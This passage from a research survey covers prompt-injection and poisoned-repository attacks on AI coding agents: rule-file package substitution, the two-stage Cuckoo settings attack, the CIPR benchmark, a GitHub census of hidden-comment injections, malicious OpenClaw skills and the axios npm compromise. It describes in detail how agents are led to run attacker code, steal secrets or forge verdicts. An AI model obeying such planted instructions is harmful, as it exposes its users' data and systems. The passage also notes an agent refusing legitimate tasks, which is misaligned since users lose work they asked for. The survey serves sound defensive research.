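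The attacks in this study were fixed in advance, whereas QueryIPI and SkillJect rewrite theirs until they work. SkillJect succeeded 29 percent of the time on both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, where crude instructions never worked, and 92 to 96 percent of the time on GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-flash. None of these studies used adaptive attacks on Claude Fable 5 or Opus 4.8, so the attack success rates of 0.4 and 1.5 percent on those models may understate the risk from an attacker who can practise on the same model.

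Adapted attacks also succeed more often than crude ones when they are delivered through rule files. Wang, Jiang and colleagues, at Duke University in the United States, planted instructions in a rule file to replace a common Python package with the attacker's version. They tested five open-weight models with 7 to 31 billion parameters in OpenHands and counted only tasks in which the agent would normally have used the real package. A handwritten instruction got the agent to import the fake package in 15 percent of cases on average. Instructions that a program had improved by trial and error did so in 79 percent of cases, and in 68 percent the resulting program also ran and loaded the package. For pandas on Qwen3-Coder, the import rate rose from 1 to 99 percent. The attacker practised on the same agent and model that the victim used, which makes the attack easier. The malicious packages behaved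 like the originals, so the programs still worked and an unsuspecting user would have seen nothing wrong.

These results suggest that model developers have largely dealt with attackers who write one obvious instruction and don't test it. Most attacks found in the wild look like this. When Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks they had found on GitHub, four of the five models never carried one out, and Jia and colleagues found that agents rejected or ignored most of the instructions in malicious skills collected from public sources. Attackers who test and revise their text are still a threat, particularly to users of smaller or open-weight models.

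Resisting an attack can also prevent an agent from doing the user's legitimate task. In Nakibly and Babo's test, Claude Opus returned no answer at all in 22 of the 43 cases. In six cases it still refused after they had removed the hidden text. An attacker who cannot hijack such an agent might still be able to stop it from working.

An agent's vulnerability also depends on the software around its model. *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (2026) tested Gemini CLI and Qwen Code on about 2,800 malicious skills each, with descriptions written by six different language models. The results depended more on the agent reading the skill than on the model that had written its description. In *Beyond the Payload*, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 was the most resistant of four agent-model combinations, and GPT-5.4 was less vulnerable in OpenCode than in Codex.

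### Vendor responses

Liu and colleagues reported their findings to the companies concerned but do not say what Cursor or GitHub changed in response. They also found a flaw in a popular open-source coding agent that let attackers run commands without the user's approval, and the project accepted their fix. Xie and colleagues promised to inform the affected companies before publicising their work widely but report no replies.

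Qu and colleagues had more success. They reported problems in four agents, and all four were confirmed by the developers or their bug-reporting programmes:

- Codex confines the agent to the project folder, but this did not stop it from writing a settings file there that would fetch packages from the attacker's registry.
- Gemini CLI automatically trusted a project's own settings when it ran unattended, so a malicious project could give the agent permission to run commands.
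- Claude Code had no separate permission prompt for the content of skills, although the agent treats that content as instructions.
- OpenHands did not tell the model that text from a repository might be untrustworthy.

Two of the problems led to fixes. The OpenHands developers added a warning to the agent's instructions, and the agent then refused all three attacks that had previously worked. Three attacks are too few to show how well the warning works in general, and a similar warning only halved SkillJect's success rate on GLM-4.7.

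Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports about poisoned tool descriptions to four vendors, who rejected them all. Responsibility is hard to assign because the tool's author wrote the description, the user chose to connect the tool, the framework only passed the description on, and the model followed it. The security policy of Haystack, one of the frameworks, makes application developers responsible for checking outside text.

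Simple checks in the framework would stop some attacks. Shaikh and Montaruli wrote a scanner that looks for suspicious patterns in tool descriptions, and it rejected 20 of their 45 attacks and 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. Some frameworks also blocked attacks by accident. Pydantic AI refuses to register two tools with the same name, which blocked attacks that reuse a legitimate tool's name and lowered the overall attack success rate to 17 percent, compared with 23 to 26 percent for most other frameworks.

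## Tests of agents working in poisoned repositories

Besides the texts that guide an agent, a software project contains files that computers run routinely, such as editor settings that specify which programs to start and tests that check the code. If an attacker puts harmful code in one of these files, it can run when someone starts the editor or runs the tests, even if the agent never obeys a planted instruction. In one study from Zhejiang University in Hangzhou, the agent writes the harmful setting itself, and in another it works in a project that an attacker has already altered.

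### A harmful setting that runs later

Many settings files can contain commands. The file that connects an outside tool to an editor, for instance, includes the command that starts the tool. Programmers rarely look at such a file again once everything works. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Cuckoo Attack*, describe an attack that takes advantage of this habit. The team is mixed, with five authors at Zhejiang University and three at EPFL in Lausanne, Switzerland. (Its first author, Xinpeng Liu, is not the Liu who led the AIShellJack study.) The attack has two stages:

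1. **Infection.** The user asks the agent to install or configure something. The agent reads an online guide that the attacker has written or altered, follows it, and writes the attacker's command into a settings file.
2. **Persistence.** The editor or another program runs the command later, each time it uses that file.

Suppose the programmer at the web shop asks an agent to install a tool for searching the shop's database. The agent follows the guide on the tool's GitHub page, and the tool works. But every time the editor starts the tool, the attacker's command also runs, with all the programmer's permissions.

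Splitting the attack in two makes it harder to notice, because the user asked for a change to the settings. In most injection attacks, the agent's interface shows it doing something the user did not ask for, such as reading a password file. The attack also lasts longer than one that relies on a retrieved document, because the command stays in the settings file after the guide is deleted. It may also stay there after an antivirus program deletes whatever the command downloaded.

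Some settings files are stored with the project, so colleagues who copy the project also copy any commands in them. Liu and colleagues identified eleven kinds of file that can contain commands and that people already use agents to edit. One kind, which controls GitHub's automated workflows, exists in 5.7 million repositories, though an attacker could not necessarily reach all of them. The experiments did not test whether an infection spreads.

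### A survey on delegating configuration

The attack requires users who let agents edit settings. Liu and colleagues asked users of AI editors to rate their willingness to delegate various tasks from 0 to 10, where 10 meant that they had already done so. They mixed the questions about settings with questions about unrelated programming tasks, so that the purpose of the survey would be less obvious. The results were as follows:

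| Task for the agent | Highly willing, or had already done it |
|---|---|
| Set up a development environment from a README | 80% |
| Create or change build files | 74% |
| Change the editor's settings | 73% |

These percentages combine intentions with experience, so they don't show how many people delegate such work. The number of participants is also unclear, because the main text gives 124 and the appendix 112. The team recruited them through professional networks and online forums, where enthusiasm for new tools is probably above average.

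Of the 64 participants who used automatic approval, which lets an agent act without asking each time, 49 knew the risks. Of those 49, 44 answered "yes" or "maybe" when asked if they would keep using it. Warning people may therefore change little, although the "maybe" answers leave some doubt.

### Nine combinations of agent and editor

Liu and colleagues tested the attack on nine combinations of agent and editor, using models from 2025 such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 4. In each case, they asked the agent to install a real tool from an altered copy of the tool's repository. The table shows whether the attacker's command later ran and how many times the user had to approve a step during the installation.

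| Agent and editor | Command ran | Approvals, automatic approval off | Approvals, automatic approval on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cline in VS Code | yes | 4 | 0 |
| GitHub Copilot in VS Code | yes | 1 | 0 |
| GitHub Copilot in JetBrains | yes | 4 | option not available |
| Augment in JetBrains | yes | 4 | 0 |
| Cursor | no | 3 | 0 |
| Trae | yes | 2 | 0 |
| Windsurf | yes | 3 | 0 |
| Lingma | yes | 5 | 1 |
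| Zed | yes | 1 | 0 |

The attack worked on eight of the nine, although the abstract describes it as validated on all nine. The agent in Cursor could also write the command into the settings file, but Cursor did not run it. Liu and colleagues suspect that Cursor rejected the particular form of the command, and they expect other settings files in Cursor to remain vulnerable.

Researchers at the security company Check Point found that Cursor continued to trust a tool's settings after the user had approved them once. Anyone able to change a shared project could later replace the command in those settings, and Cursor would run the new command each time the user opened the project.

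The table shows where the attack can work but not how often, because the study gives no success rates. An agent that writes the command in one attempt out of five would get the same "yes" as one that writes it every time. It is also hard to tell from the approval counts how well users are protected. Cline asked for approval up to four times, but only one of those requests concerned the malicious instruction, and nobody measured how many users would have refused it.

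Later work suggests the problem is widespread. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the security researcher Ari Marzouk had found more than 30 flaws in AI editors, and that every editor he tested was vulnerable. Of these flaws, 24 received numbers in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Like the Cuckoo attack, attacks that exploit these flaws combine planted instructions with legitimate editor features.

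### The vendor checklist

Liu and colleagues turned their findings into seven checks for companies that make AI editors:

1. Can the user see what the agent has read online?
2. Does the summary of planned steps reveal what the agent will write, or only which file it will edit?
3. Does the editor restrict the agent to the files it needs?
4. Does the editor show changes to files as the agent makes them?
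5. Do the changes take effect only after the user approves them?
6. Can the user follow the commands while they run?
7. Does the user have to approve commands before they run?

Products often failed these checks, and the result could depend on the combination of product and editor. GitHub Copilot could edit only the current project in VS Code, but any of the user's files in JetBrains. Trae changed files before the user had confirmed the edit. For the sixth check, the team used earlier research in which people needed about 4.5 seconds to understand a line of code. Most of the editors started the next command sooner than that.

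All seven checks concern the first stage, so they would not help a programmer whose project already contains a harmful setting, such as one written by a colleague's agent. A useful eighth check would test whether the editor shows a command from a settings file and asks for approval before running it for the first time, and again whenever the command changes. That would also address the flaw Check Point Research found in Cursor.

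Liu and colleagues reported the problem to all the affected vendors. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, and ByteDance, which makes Trae, confirmed it. When a vendor did not reply within ten days, the team applied for a CVE number, and those applications were still under review when the paper came out. The team also proposed a new type of software weakness to MITRE, which maintains a public list of such types, and MITRE accepted the proposal for public review. The purpose of that review is to find out whether others agree that the discovery is new and important, but the team takes MITRE's acceptance as confirmation that it is.

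### CIPR: the same attack with different requests

Most studies of attacks on agents vary what the attacker does. In *Beyond the Payload*, six researchers at Zhejiang University instead kept the attacker's goal fixed and varied what the user asks for. Their benchmark, CIPR (Coding In Poisoned Repos), uses 20 real open-source projects, five each in Python, JavaScript, C and Java. The user gives the agent one of four tasks:

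- set up the project so that it runs;
- run the project's tests and make sure they pass;
- fix a bug, based on a real report;
- add a feature, based on a real request.

For the setup task, the harmful code is in a configuration file. For the other three, it is in a test file. The researchers phrased each request in four styles and gave the agent three sets of background instructions: none, ordinary skills from GitHub, or the same kind of skills plus security rules. There were also two versions of the harmful code, which differed only in where most of it was stored:

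4 tasks × 4 styles × 3 sets of instructions × 20 projects × 2 versions = 1,920 trials

The main experiment used Codex with GPT-5.4 and ran each trial once. The harmful code tried to send a file from the computer to a server that stood in for the attacker's, and an attack counted as successful only if the file's contents arrived. This is much stricter than AIShellJack's test, which counted a command as a success once it had started.

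GPT-4o read the record of each trial and judged whether the agent had raised an alert. Avoiding the harmful code by luck or giving only general security advice did not count as an alert. In a sample of 192 trials, human reviewers and GPT-4o each found 20 alerts, but only 17 were the same, so GPT-4o's totals are more reliable than its verdict on any one trial.

| Task | Attack success rate | Alert rate |
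|---|---|---|
| Run tests | 45.5% | 9.4% |
| Set up the project | 24.9% | 34.9% |
| Add a feature | 14.8% | 1.5% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% | 1.3% |

The researchers report a 4.5-fold gap between the highest and lowest success rates, but 45.5% is about 5.3 times 8.6%. Either gap is far too large to be chance.

Agents were safer when fixing bugs, probably because an agent doing this reads and edits selected files and may run few of the project's tests, so the harmful code often never starts. An agent that must get all the tests to pass will probably run the poisoned file, perhaps several times. Greater care does not explain the difference, because the agents raised an alert in only about one trial in 75.

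### An audited setup file and an executed test file

The researchers followed two trials in axios, a popular JavaScript library for sending web requests. Both tasks were given to the agent in the same style. When the task was to set up the project, the agent read the file that lists its packages and setup commands, noticed a suspicious command that would run before the installation, and warned the user before starting anything. When the task was to run the tests, the agent read a file that prepares a server for them, treated it as part of the test setup, and ran it. Some tests failed, so the agent tried to fix them and ran them again. The attack succeeded, and the agent never mentioned the harmful code.

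The totals fit this pair of cases. The researchers recorded whether the agent had read the poisoned file in the trials without background instructions. Their percentages convert into these counts:

| Task | Attacks that succeeded when the agent read the file | Attacks that succeeded when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Set up the project | 37 of 140 (26%) | 11 of 22 (50%) |
| Run tests | 59 of 115 (51%) | 12 of 44 (27%) |

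When the agent had read the file, the attack succeeded about half as often during setup but more often during testing. The testing result is perhaps because agents that did more work both opened more files and ran more tests. To protect the user, the agent therefore has to look for something wrong as well as read the file.

The researchers conclude that the task determines how an agent interprets a file. This is plausible, but the harmful code was in a configuration file for one task and a test file for the other, so the type of file could also explain the result. Agents may find an odd command more suspicious in a short list of settings than in a long test program, whatever the task. Asking an agent to run the tests in a project with a poisoned configuration file would help to separate the two explanations. The comparison between running tests and fixing bugs does not have this problem,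 because the harmful code was in a test file both times.

### The wording of the request

To find realistic styles, the researchers collected 1,296 requests from screenshots on the social networks X and Xiaohongshu and kept 635. A language model scored each request on twelve features, such as directness, vagueness and typing errors, and a program sorted them into 15 groups. The researchers then ran a preliminary test and chose the three groups whose attack results differed most from those of a plain request. This selection tends to exaggerate the effect of style, because some results are extreme by chance.

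The table combines the three sets of background instructions and gives the attack success rate.

| Task | Plain | Chatty and vague | Terse | Vague, with typing errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run tests | 51.3% | 40.8% | 41.7% | 48.3% |
| Set up the project | 28.7% | 27.5% | 13.3% | 30.0% |
| Add a feature | 14.2% | 12.5% | 15.8% | 16.7% |
| Fix a bug | 9.2% | 3.4% | 10.9% | 10.9% |
| All tasks | 25.8% | 21.1% | 20.5% | 26.5% |

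Only the terse style showed a statistically significant difference from the plain one. After adjustment for the task and the background instructions, the odds of a successful attack were 29 percent lower with the terse style (95 percent confidence interval, 2 to 49 percent). With three styles to compare, one such result is weak evidence. Typing errors made almost no difference overall.

*Beyond the Payload* gives two conflicting explanations for the drop under the terse style. In the main results, it attributes the drop to agents exploring the project more thoroughly when a request leaves out details, and so discovering the poisoned file, but in the case study it attributes the drop to agents doing less. In a keyboard software project, the agent made 52 tool calls and ran six test commands after the plain request. After the terse one, it made 37 tool calls, ran two test commands, and never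 reached the poisoned test.

The second explanation fits the data better. If agents had discovered more poisoned files, they should have read them more often and raised more alerts. With terse requests, they read them slightly less often than with plain requests (82.5 percent of trials without background instructions, compared with 83.9) and raised fewer alerts overall (10.6 percent, compared with 12.7). But the keyboard case is an odd example, because its task was to resolve a reported issue, and terse requests did not lower the success rate for bugs or features. Most of the drop came from setup tasks, for which the paper gives no comparable case.

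The researchers suggest that agents should automatically rewrite users' requests in a clear, complete style before acting on them. But in their own tests, attacks succeeded more often with plain requests than with terse ones, which is evidence against rewriting as a security measure. Terse requests are no defence either if they lower the success rate only because the agent leaves part of the job undone.

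### The disagreement with AIShellJack

CIPR and the AIShellJack study put the attack in different places. This may explain why CIPR seems to contradict the AIShellJack study, in which Liu and colleagues found that the user's request hardly mattered.

An agent consults a poisoned rule file for every task, but it might never run the files that contain CIPR's harmful code. The user's task therefore matters far more in CIPR, because it largely determines which files run. Once a test starts, the harmful code takes effect without needing to persuade the model.

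The studies' results on wording alone are nearly consistent. The gap between terse and plain requests in CIPR is about five percentage points, equivalent to one of the 20 attacks that AIShellJack tried with each request. AIShellJack's test was too small to detect a gap that small, though it could have detected a fall like the one from 45.5 to 8.6 percent and found none.

Users can reduce the risk from a poisoned test by not asking an agent to run a stranger's tests on a computer that holds passwords, but choosing a different task does little to protect them from a poisoned rule file.

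### Security rules and late warnings

The security rules for the agent in CIPR included not running unverified code and asking before contacting the network. The table gives the attack success rate followed by the alert rate.

| Task | No background instructions | Ordinary skills | Ordinary skills and security rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run tests | 44.7%, 8.2% | 48.8%, 8.1% | 43.1%, 11.9% |
| Set up the project | 29.6%, 30.9% | 26.3%, 31.3% | 18.8%, 42.5% |
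| Add a feature | 11.9%, 1.3% | 16.9%, 0.6% | 15.6%, 2.5% |
| Fix a bug | 4.4%, 1.3% | 9.6%, 0% | 11.9%, 2.5% |
| All tasks | 22.6%, 10.5% | 25.5%, 10.1% | 22.3%, 14.8% |

Overall, the security rules raised the alert rate by nearly half, but the attack success rate was almost the same as with no instructions. The researchers attribute this to many warnings coming too late. A poisoned test can send a file within moments of starting, before the agent sees the test's output. The agent can then tell the user what happened but cannot get the file back. The totals do not show how many trials had both a successful attack and an alert, so this explanation is likely but not proven.

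The results for separate tasks partly support this. During setup, an agent can read the configuration file before installing anything, so a warning can come in time. On setup tasks, the success rate was 10.8 points lower with security rules than without any instructions. When the user asked the agent to run the tests, it was only 1.6 points lower.

The rate for bug fixing instead rose from 4.4 to 11.9 percent, which helps explain why the total stayed flat. Most of that increase was already present with ordinary skills, so the security rules probably did not cause it. Ordinary skills may encourage agents to test their work more often, though the experiment did not check this. Adding security rules to ordinary skills lowered the total success rate by about three points, which could be chance.

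Even the effect on alerts is uncertain for other agents. In a smaller test of Codex with GPT-5.5, the alert rate was 12.5 percent both with and without the security rules. OpenCode and Claude Code raised no alerts in 1,188 trials with ordinary skills or security rules, although they had raised some without them. Zero alerts in every one of these groups looks more like a measurement fault than a change in the agents' behaviour.

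CIPR recommends stopping the agent automatically when an alert is raised, and checking configuration and test files more strictly than ordinary edits before running them. Both measures are meant to address late warnings, but CIPR tested neither. For the automatic stop to work, the alert would also have to come before the harmful code starts.

### Differences between agents

The researchers repeated the trials without background instructions on three other combinations of agent and model.

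| Agent and model | Run tests | Set up | Add a feature | Fix a bug | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 44.7% | 29.6% | 11.9% | 4.4% | 22.6% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 41.9% | 23.8% | 15.6% | 10.6% | 23.0% |
| OpenCode, GPT-5.4 | 13.1% | 12.2% | 5.0% | 0.6% | 7.7% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 12.2% | 7.6% | 1.9% | 4.6% | 6.6% |

Running tests was the riskiest task for every agent, but it was clearly riskier than setup only for Codex. For OpenCode, the rates for the two tasks were nearly equal. Agents raised fewer alerts when they fixed bugs or added features than when they ran tests, although the researchers write that running tests always had the lowest alert rate.

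The attack's low success rate against Claude Code may not reflect caution by the agent. In the same results, Claude Code completed none of its 610 tasks. Either the check for completed tasks did not work with Claude Code, or the agent rarely got far enough to run the harmful code. OpenCode completed 21 percent of its tasks and Codex with GPT-5.4 completed 37 percent, so the less vulnerable agents also appear to have done less work. These completion rates are doubtful, however, because another table in the paper gives 64 percent for the same Codex trials.

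GPT-5.4's success rate differed by 15 points between the agent programs Codex and OpenCode, but replacing it with GPT-5.5 in Codex barely changed the rate. In *Trojan Horse*, which tested newer models on poisoned repositories, the model mattered more than the agent program. Changing the model shifted the success rate by 22 to 31 points, while changing the agent program shifted it by at most 9.1 points.

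### Trials without human approval

Every agent in CIPR worked fully autonomously, with permission to run any command, so the success rates apply to people who use automatic approval. The experiment does not show how many attacks a person would have stopped. It tested only data theft, and the rates may differ for code that deletes files or installs a backdoor. The true uncertainty is also greater than the reported confidence intervals indicate, because trials in the same project resemble one another and 20 projects is a small sample.

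Requiring a programmer's approval might help less against a poisoned test file than against a planted instruction. A programmer who sees an agent trying to send passwords to an unknown address has a good reason to refuse. But when an agent asks permission to run the project's tests, the programmer has just told it to do that, and the permission request doesn't show what the test files contain.

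## Attacks observed on GitHub and in package and skill registries

In nearly all the attack experiments so far, the researchers themselves exposed the model or agent to the attack. Their success rates measure how often an attack works once an agent encounters it, not how often agents encounter attacks in ordinary work. Measuring that requires searching live platforms, and most of the teams that have done so work outside China.

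### The GitHub census

The largest search is the November 2026 census by Nakibly (Radware, a security company, and the Technion in Israel) and Babo (Radware). They looked for text hidden from human readers, nearly always in HTML comments, which are in a page's source but aren't displayed. The search covered all 95 million public issues and pull requests created from June to September 2026, plus about 48 million items, including comments, from GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity.

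| Step | Items left |
|---|---|
| All issues, pull requests and comments | 142,716,078 |
| Contain hidden text, apart from routine machine markers | 4,902,477 |
| A fast language model suspects instructions to an agent | 34,448 |
| A stronger model agrees | 13,141 |
| The text does not come from the project's own template | 5,251 |
| A person confirms the finding | 2,281 |

The template step matters because GitHub copies a project's form into every new issue or pull request, so a hidden note in the form looks as if each visitor had written it. The manual review was just as necessary, because people confirmed only 32 of the 1,019 remaining items that the stronger model had labelled as attacks. They also found 11 attacks among items the model had labelled as something else. However, nobody reviewed the items that the two models discarded.

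Nakibly and Babo count hidden text as an attack if it is meant to make someone else's agent act against its owner's interests. Only 43 of the 2,281 findings fit this definition. Two thirds were projects' messages to their own agents, for instance to stop two agents from working on the same issue. The rest restricted what agents could do or steered what they wrote, such as a request that an AI reviewer comment in Japanese.

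The attackers put 39 of the 43 attacks in issues, where the maintainers' agents would read them. In 24 cases they addressed a particular agent that the project runs, and in nine they named that agent's real tools or output fields, so they must have studied how the project uses it. Nineteen attacks targeted projects of Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic.

Nineteen of the 43 tried to steal secrets such as access tokens, and eight tried to forge an agent's verdict on an issue. But some of the 43 are less alarming. Eleven came from a single account, which posted the same issue in its own repositories to make visiting agents give it stars and follow it. Without those 11, the rate falls from one in 3.3 million items to about one in 4.5 million. Another six sent data to services that security researchers often use to test whether an attack works, so a few of the attackers may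 have been researchers.

An attack in a README comes from the project's owners and targets visitors' agents. Nakibly and Babo found such attacks in four of the two million most-starred repositories, two of which were renamed copies of the other two. One of the two distinct texts told language models to buy a cryptocurrency token. The other told coding agents to carry out a long installation and training process without asking the user for confirmation, though the owners may have meant this as a convenience. A further search of 250,000 new repositories found no README attacks.

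Thirty-four of the 43 attacks in issues and pull requests were still online and unchanged on November 10. Only one targeted project had deleted the issue or pull request containing the attack. Maintainers had closed some of the others, but agents can still read the text of a closed issue.

In the offline replay, only GPT-5.6 Luna obeyed any of the attacks. It carried out eight of the 43, or 19 percent (95 percent confidence interval, about 10 to 33 percent). Seven of those eight targeted agents that sort new issues. Small, fast models are a natural choice for that job because the agent runs every time someone files an issue. Luna followed half of the attempts to forge a verdict but four of the 19 attempts to steal secrets. The tools were dummies and each model gave a single response, so a real agent could do better or worse.

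None of the attacks succeeded once the researchers had removed the hidden comments. This result was almost inevitable, because the model no longer received the hidden text and the counting rule excluded any action that the same model took without it. Still, removing hidden comments is an easy defence against this kind of attack, and GitHub already does it for its own cloud agent. But it also removes the messages projects send to their own agents, so Nakibly and Babo recommend removing hidden text only when outsiders wrote it.

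The census misses instructions in plain view and anything in rule files, program code or commit messages. It would also miss a malicious test or build file like those in CIPR. Its coverage of comments is thin, because in August 2026 GH Archive held only about 2 percent of the issues the full crawl found. The 43 attacks are therefore a minimum for one type of attack.

### Malicious skills on the OpenClaw marketplace

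Malicious skills have been far easier to find. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released in November 2025. It takes requests through messaging apps and runs commands on users' computers (Li, Shu and colleagues, *ASTELD*, 2026). It is a general assistant, but it loads skills much as coding agents do. Its marketplace, ClawHub, let anyone publish a skill from an account more than a week old, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026).

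The security company Koi audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub in early 2026 and found 341 malicious ones, or 12 percent. SC Media reports that 335 of them seemed to belong to one campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc. Other counts differ widely:

- Koi later raised its own count to 824 as the marketplace grew, according to *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026).
- By February 5, the Chinese security company Antiy had attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677.
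- The security company Snyk confirmed 76 by hand, in *Technical Report* (2026), but did not have time to review everything its scanner had flagged.

These figures come from different dates and are based on different standards of proof, so they don't show a trend. They also count skills on offer rather than victims. Download numbers would be a poor estimate of the number of victims, because the attackers inflated them to make their skills look popular.

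Two teams from Chinese universities have made their own field measurements. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examines 703 malicious skills from ClawHub. Four of its eight authors work at Sichuan University or Nankai University, and the other four in Singapore. Two accounts published 81 percent of the skills, and 86 percent of the skills used the same trick of listing malware as a required program.

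This trick can deceive a person or an agent. Some skills sent users to a page with a command to paste into their terminal, while others gave instructions that the agent could follow by itself. Once running, the malware steals passwords or cryptocurrency without further help from the agent. The marketplace data do not show whether a person or an agent ran the malware, so most of these cases cannot be attributed to either with confidence.

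The same ambiguity probably explains a large disagreement in the literature. *SoK* (2026), a review of agent skills, reports prompt injection in 91 percent of malicious skills, whereas Guo and colleagues report almost none in their sample. Yet their example of prompt injection is a fake prerequisite, a pattern they then count as malware delivery.

Only 12 of the 703 skills were clearly aimed at the agent itself. One changed Claude Code's settings so that every new session fetched and ran the attacker's code, even if the user never opened the skill again. This resembles the Cuckoo attack, in which a harmful setting outlasts the task that created it. Another skill rewrote the agent's stated purpose and told it to collect the internal prompts of other agents.

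ClawHub responded to the first wave by screening skills with VirusTotal, a service that combines many antivirus programs. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, nevertheless found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked between February and May 2026. Three delivered or tried to deliver ordinary malware. The other two did their harm through the agent:

- One offered financial advice to users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. It made the agent download a list of products from the publisher and recommend them through links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the list at any time.
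- The other had agents pool their users' cryptocurrency in the publisher's wallet, so that the publisher could buy a new token cheaply before its public launch.

An antivirus program has little to detect in either case, because the harm lies in what the agent recommends or pays for. Guo and colleagues measured a similar weakness in VirusTotal, which caught only 22 percent of the malicious skills in their full collection but scored 66 percentage points higher on the skills from ClawHub, where fake prerequisites dominate. The team generated most of the full collection with its own program, so the lower figure suggests how much VirusTotal would miss if attackers changed their methods, not how much it misses in today's marketplace.

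The other Chinese measurement, *MalSkills* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), came from Huazhong University of Science and Technology and the Chinese company Ant Group. It scanned 150,108 skills across seven registries. Its program flagged 620, and human reviewers judged 400 of those to be malicious, although the platforms had not yet confirmed the reports. That is one skill in 375, compared with one in eight in Koi's first audit. Koi examined a new marketplace in the middle of a large campaign, while *MalSkills* covered a much wider range of registries and counted only skills that its program had flagged.

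### The axios compromise and slopsquatting

In the best-documented package attack here, an attacker published two malicious versions of axios, the JavaScript library that also appeared in CIPR, on March 31, 2026. Larsen, Lenz and colleagues (2026), who work at Google, report in *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package* that these versions brought in a second package, which installed a remote-control program on Windows, macOS and Linux. They attribute the attack to a financially motivated group with links to North Korea.

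In *Re: Axios Supply-Chain Attack*, a post to a security mailing list, Solar Designer (2026) quotes the lead maintainer's account of the deception. The attackers posed as the founder of a real company, invited the maintainer to a convincing Slack workspace and arranged a video meeting. During the meeting, the maintainer saw a message that something on the computer was out of date and installed the supposed update, which gave the attackers control of the computer and access to the npm account.

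npm removed the malicious versions after just under three hours. Axios normally has over 100 million downloads a week, or about 1.7 million in that length of time, but many of those would have been of older versions. NVISO's *The Axios npm supply chain incident* reports that the company detected the attack mainly on its customers' developer workstations and in Docker containers, which are isolated environments for running programs. Google's warning that hundreds of thousands of stolen secrets might be circulating refers to several recent attacks together, so it is not a measure of the damage from axios.

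OpenAI reports in *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) that an automated process for signing its Mac applications downloaded and ran one of the malicious versions. The process did not specify the exact version of a component it used and had no waiting period for new packages. OpenAI concluded that the attackers had probably not obtained the signing certificate, but replaced it anyway. It found no evidence that they had accessed user data.

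Neither Google nor OpenAI mentions an AI agent in its account of the attack, but an agent that installed the new version of axios during those three hours would have received the same malware as a person. Checking for invented package names, as PackMonitor does, would not have helped, because axios was the correct package. A rule against installing versions less than a day old would have protected both people and agents from this attack.

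The axios compromise was also not slopsquatting. *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2026) describes the planted package, plain-crypto-js, as an imitation of a real package, crypto-js. A proven case of slopsquatting would require someone to have installed malware under an invented name because a model recommended it.

None of the cases described earlier qualifies. Lanyado's package was harmless, and the Israeli startup took its names from companies' documentation. The malware that Churilov found on npm under an invented name comes closest, but there is no record of anyone installing it on a model's advice.

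### Rare attacks with high success rates

Attacks on agents can be very rare and still succeed often when an agent meets one. The two rates are separate factors in the same product:

expected successful attacks = items the agent reads × share that contain an attack × success rate when the agent reads one

The table applies this to an agent that sorts new issues for a year. All the inputs are assumptions. The first row uses the average attack frequency from the census, and the first two rows use Luna's success rate. Four attacks a year is roughly the rate for Google's Gemini CLI project in the census. The last row assumes a much more resistant model.

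| Project | Attacks the agent reads in a year | Success rate per attack | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary project, 10,000 issues | 0.003 | 19% | 0.06% |
| Prominent project | 4 | 19% | 57% |
| Prominent project, resistant model | 4 | 1% | 4% |

The second figure is 1 − 0.81⁴, which treats the four attempts as independent. The true chance is lower if the attacker keeps sending variations on an instruction that the model always ignores, and higher if the attacker practises on the same model first.

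The average of one attack in 3.3 million items therefore understates the risk to maintainers of a famous project, whom attackers deliberately seek out. The risk also depends heavily on where the items come from. Someone who picked 20 skills at random would have a 5 percent chance of getting at least one malicious one at the rate the Wuhan team found, and a 92 percent chance at the rate in Koi's first audit. Laboratory results such as those for AIShellJack and DDIPE can supply only the last factor of the formula.

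## How software-engineering research in China shaped the work

Chinese universities are strong in software engineering, the study of how people write, test and maintain programs, and many of the attacks on code models and defences against them use its tools. This suggests that software engineering set the direction of the Chinese research. The best evidence for such influence is that the same people worked in both areas, or that a study cites the earlier method or data it builds on. Similarity between methods is weaker evidence, because researchers in computer security and AI also use many of the same methods.

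### China's share of the field

*Early Reflections on How Large Language Models are Reshaping Software Engineering Research* (Williams, Kyrkos and colleagues, 2026) examines all 1,918 papers in the research and industry tracks of ICSE, the field's leading conference, from 2019 to 2026. The table shows the share of papers with at least one author in each place. A paper with authors in several places counts once for each.

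| Place | All papers, 2019–2022 | Papers without language models, 2023–2026 | Papers on language models, 2023–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | 32% | 39% | 45% |
| United States | 48% | 36% | 32% |
| Singapore | 7% | 7% | 14% |
| Hong Kong | 4% | 7% | 6% |

Some papers have authors in both mainland China and Hong Kong, so the combined share for language models is between 45 and 51 percent. The mainland work is also concentrated, with five of the 82 participating institutions appearing on more than half of the 207 papers.

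With a share this large, Chinese universities would probably produce many papers on attacking code models even if their software engineers had no special interest in attacks. International teams are also common in the field, and 48 percent of the research track's papers on language models have authors in more than one country. These figures cover only ICSE, and the shares at FSE and ASE, two other major conferences, may differ.

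### Research groups and their earlier work

The influence is easiest to trace at Nanjing University's State Key Laboratory for Novel Software Technology. *Survey on Security of Deep Code Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2023) has ten authors, nine at the university and one at Soochow University. This Chinese-language review covers 32 papers published up to November 2023 and describes the security of code models as a focal point of software engineering. Sun also led the work on BADCODE, and Chen led the later English-language review of 68 papers.

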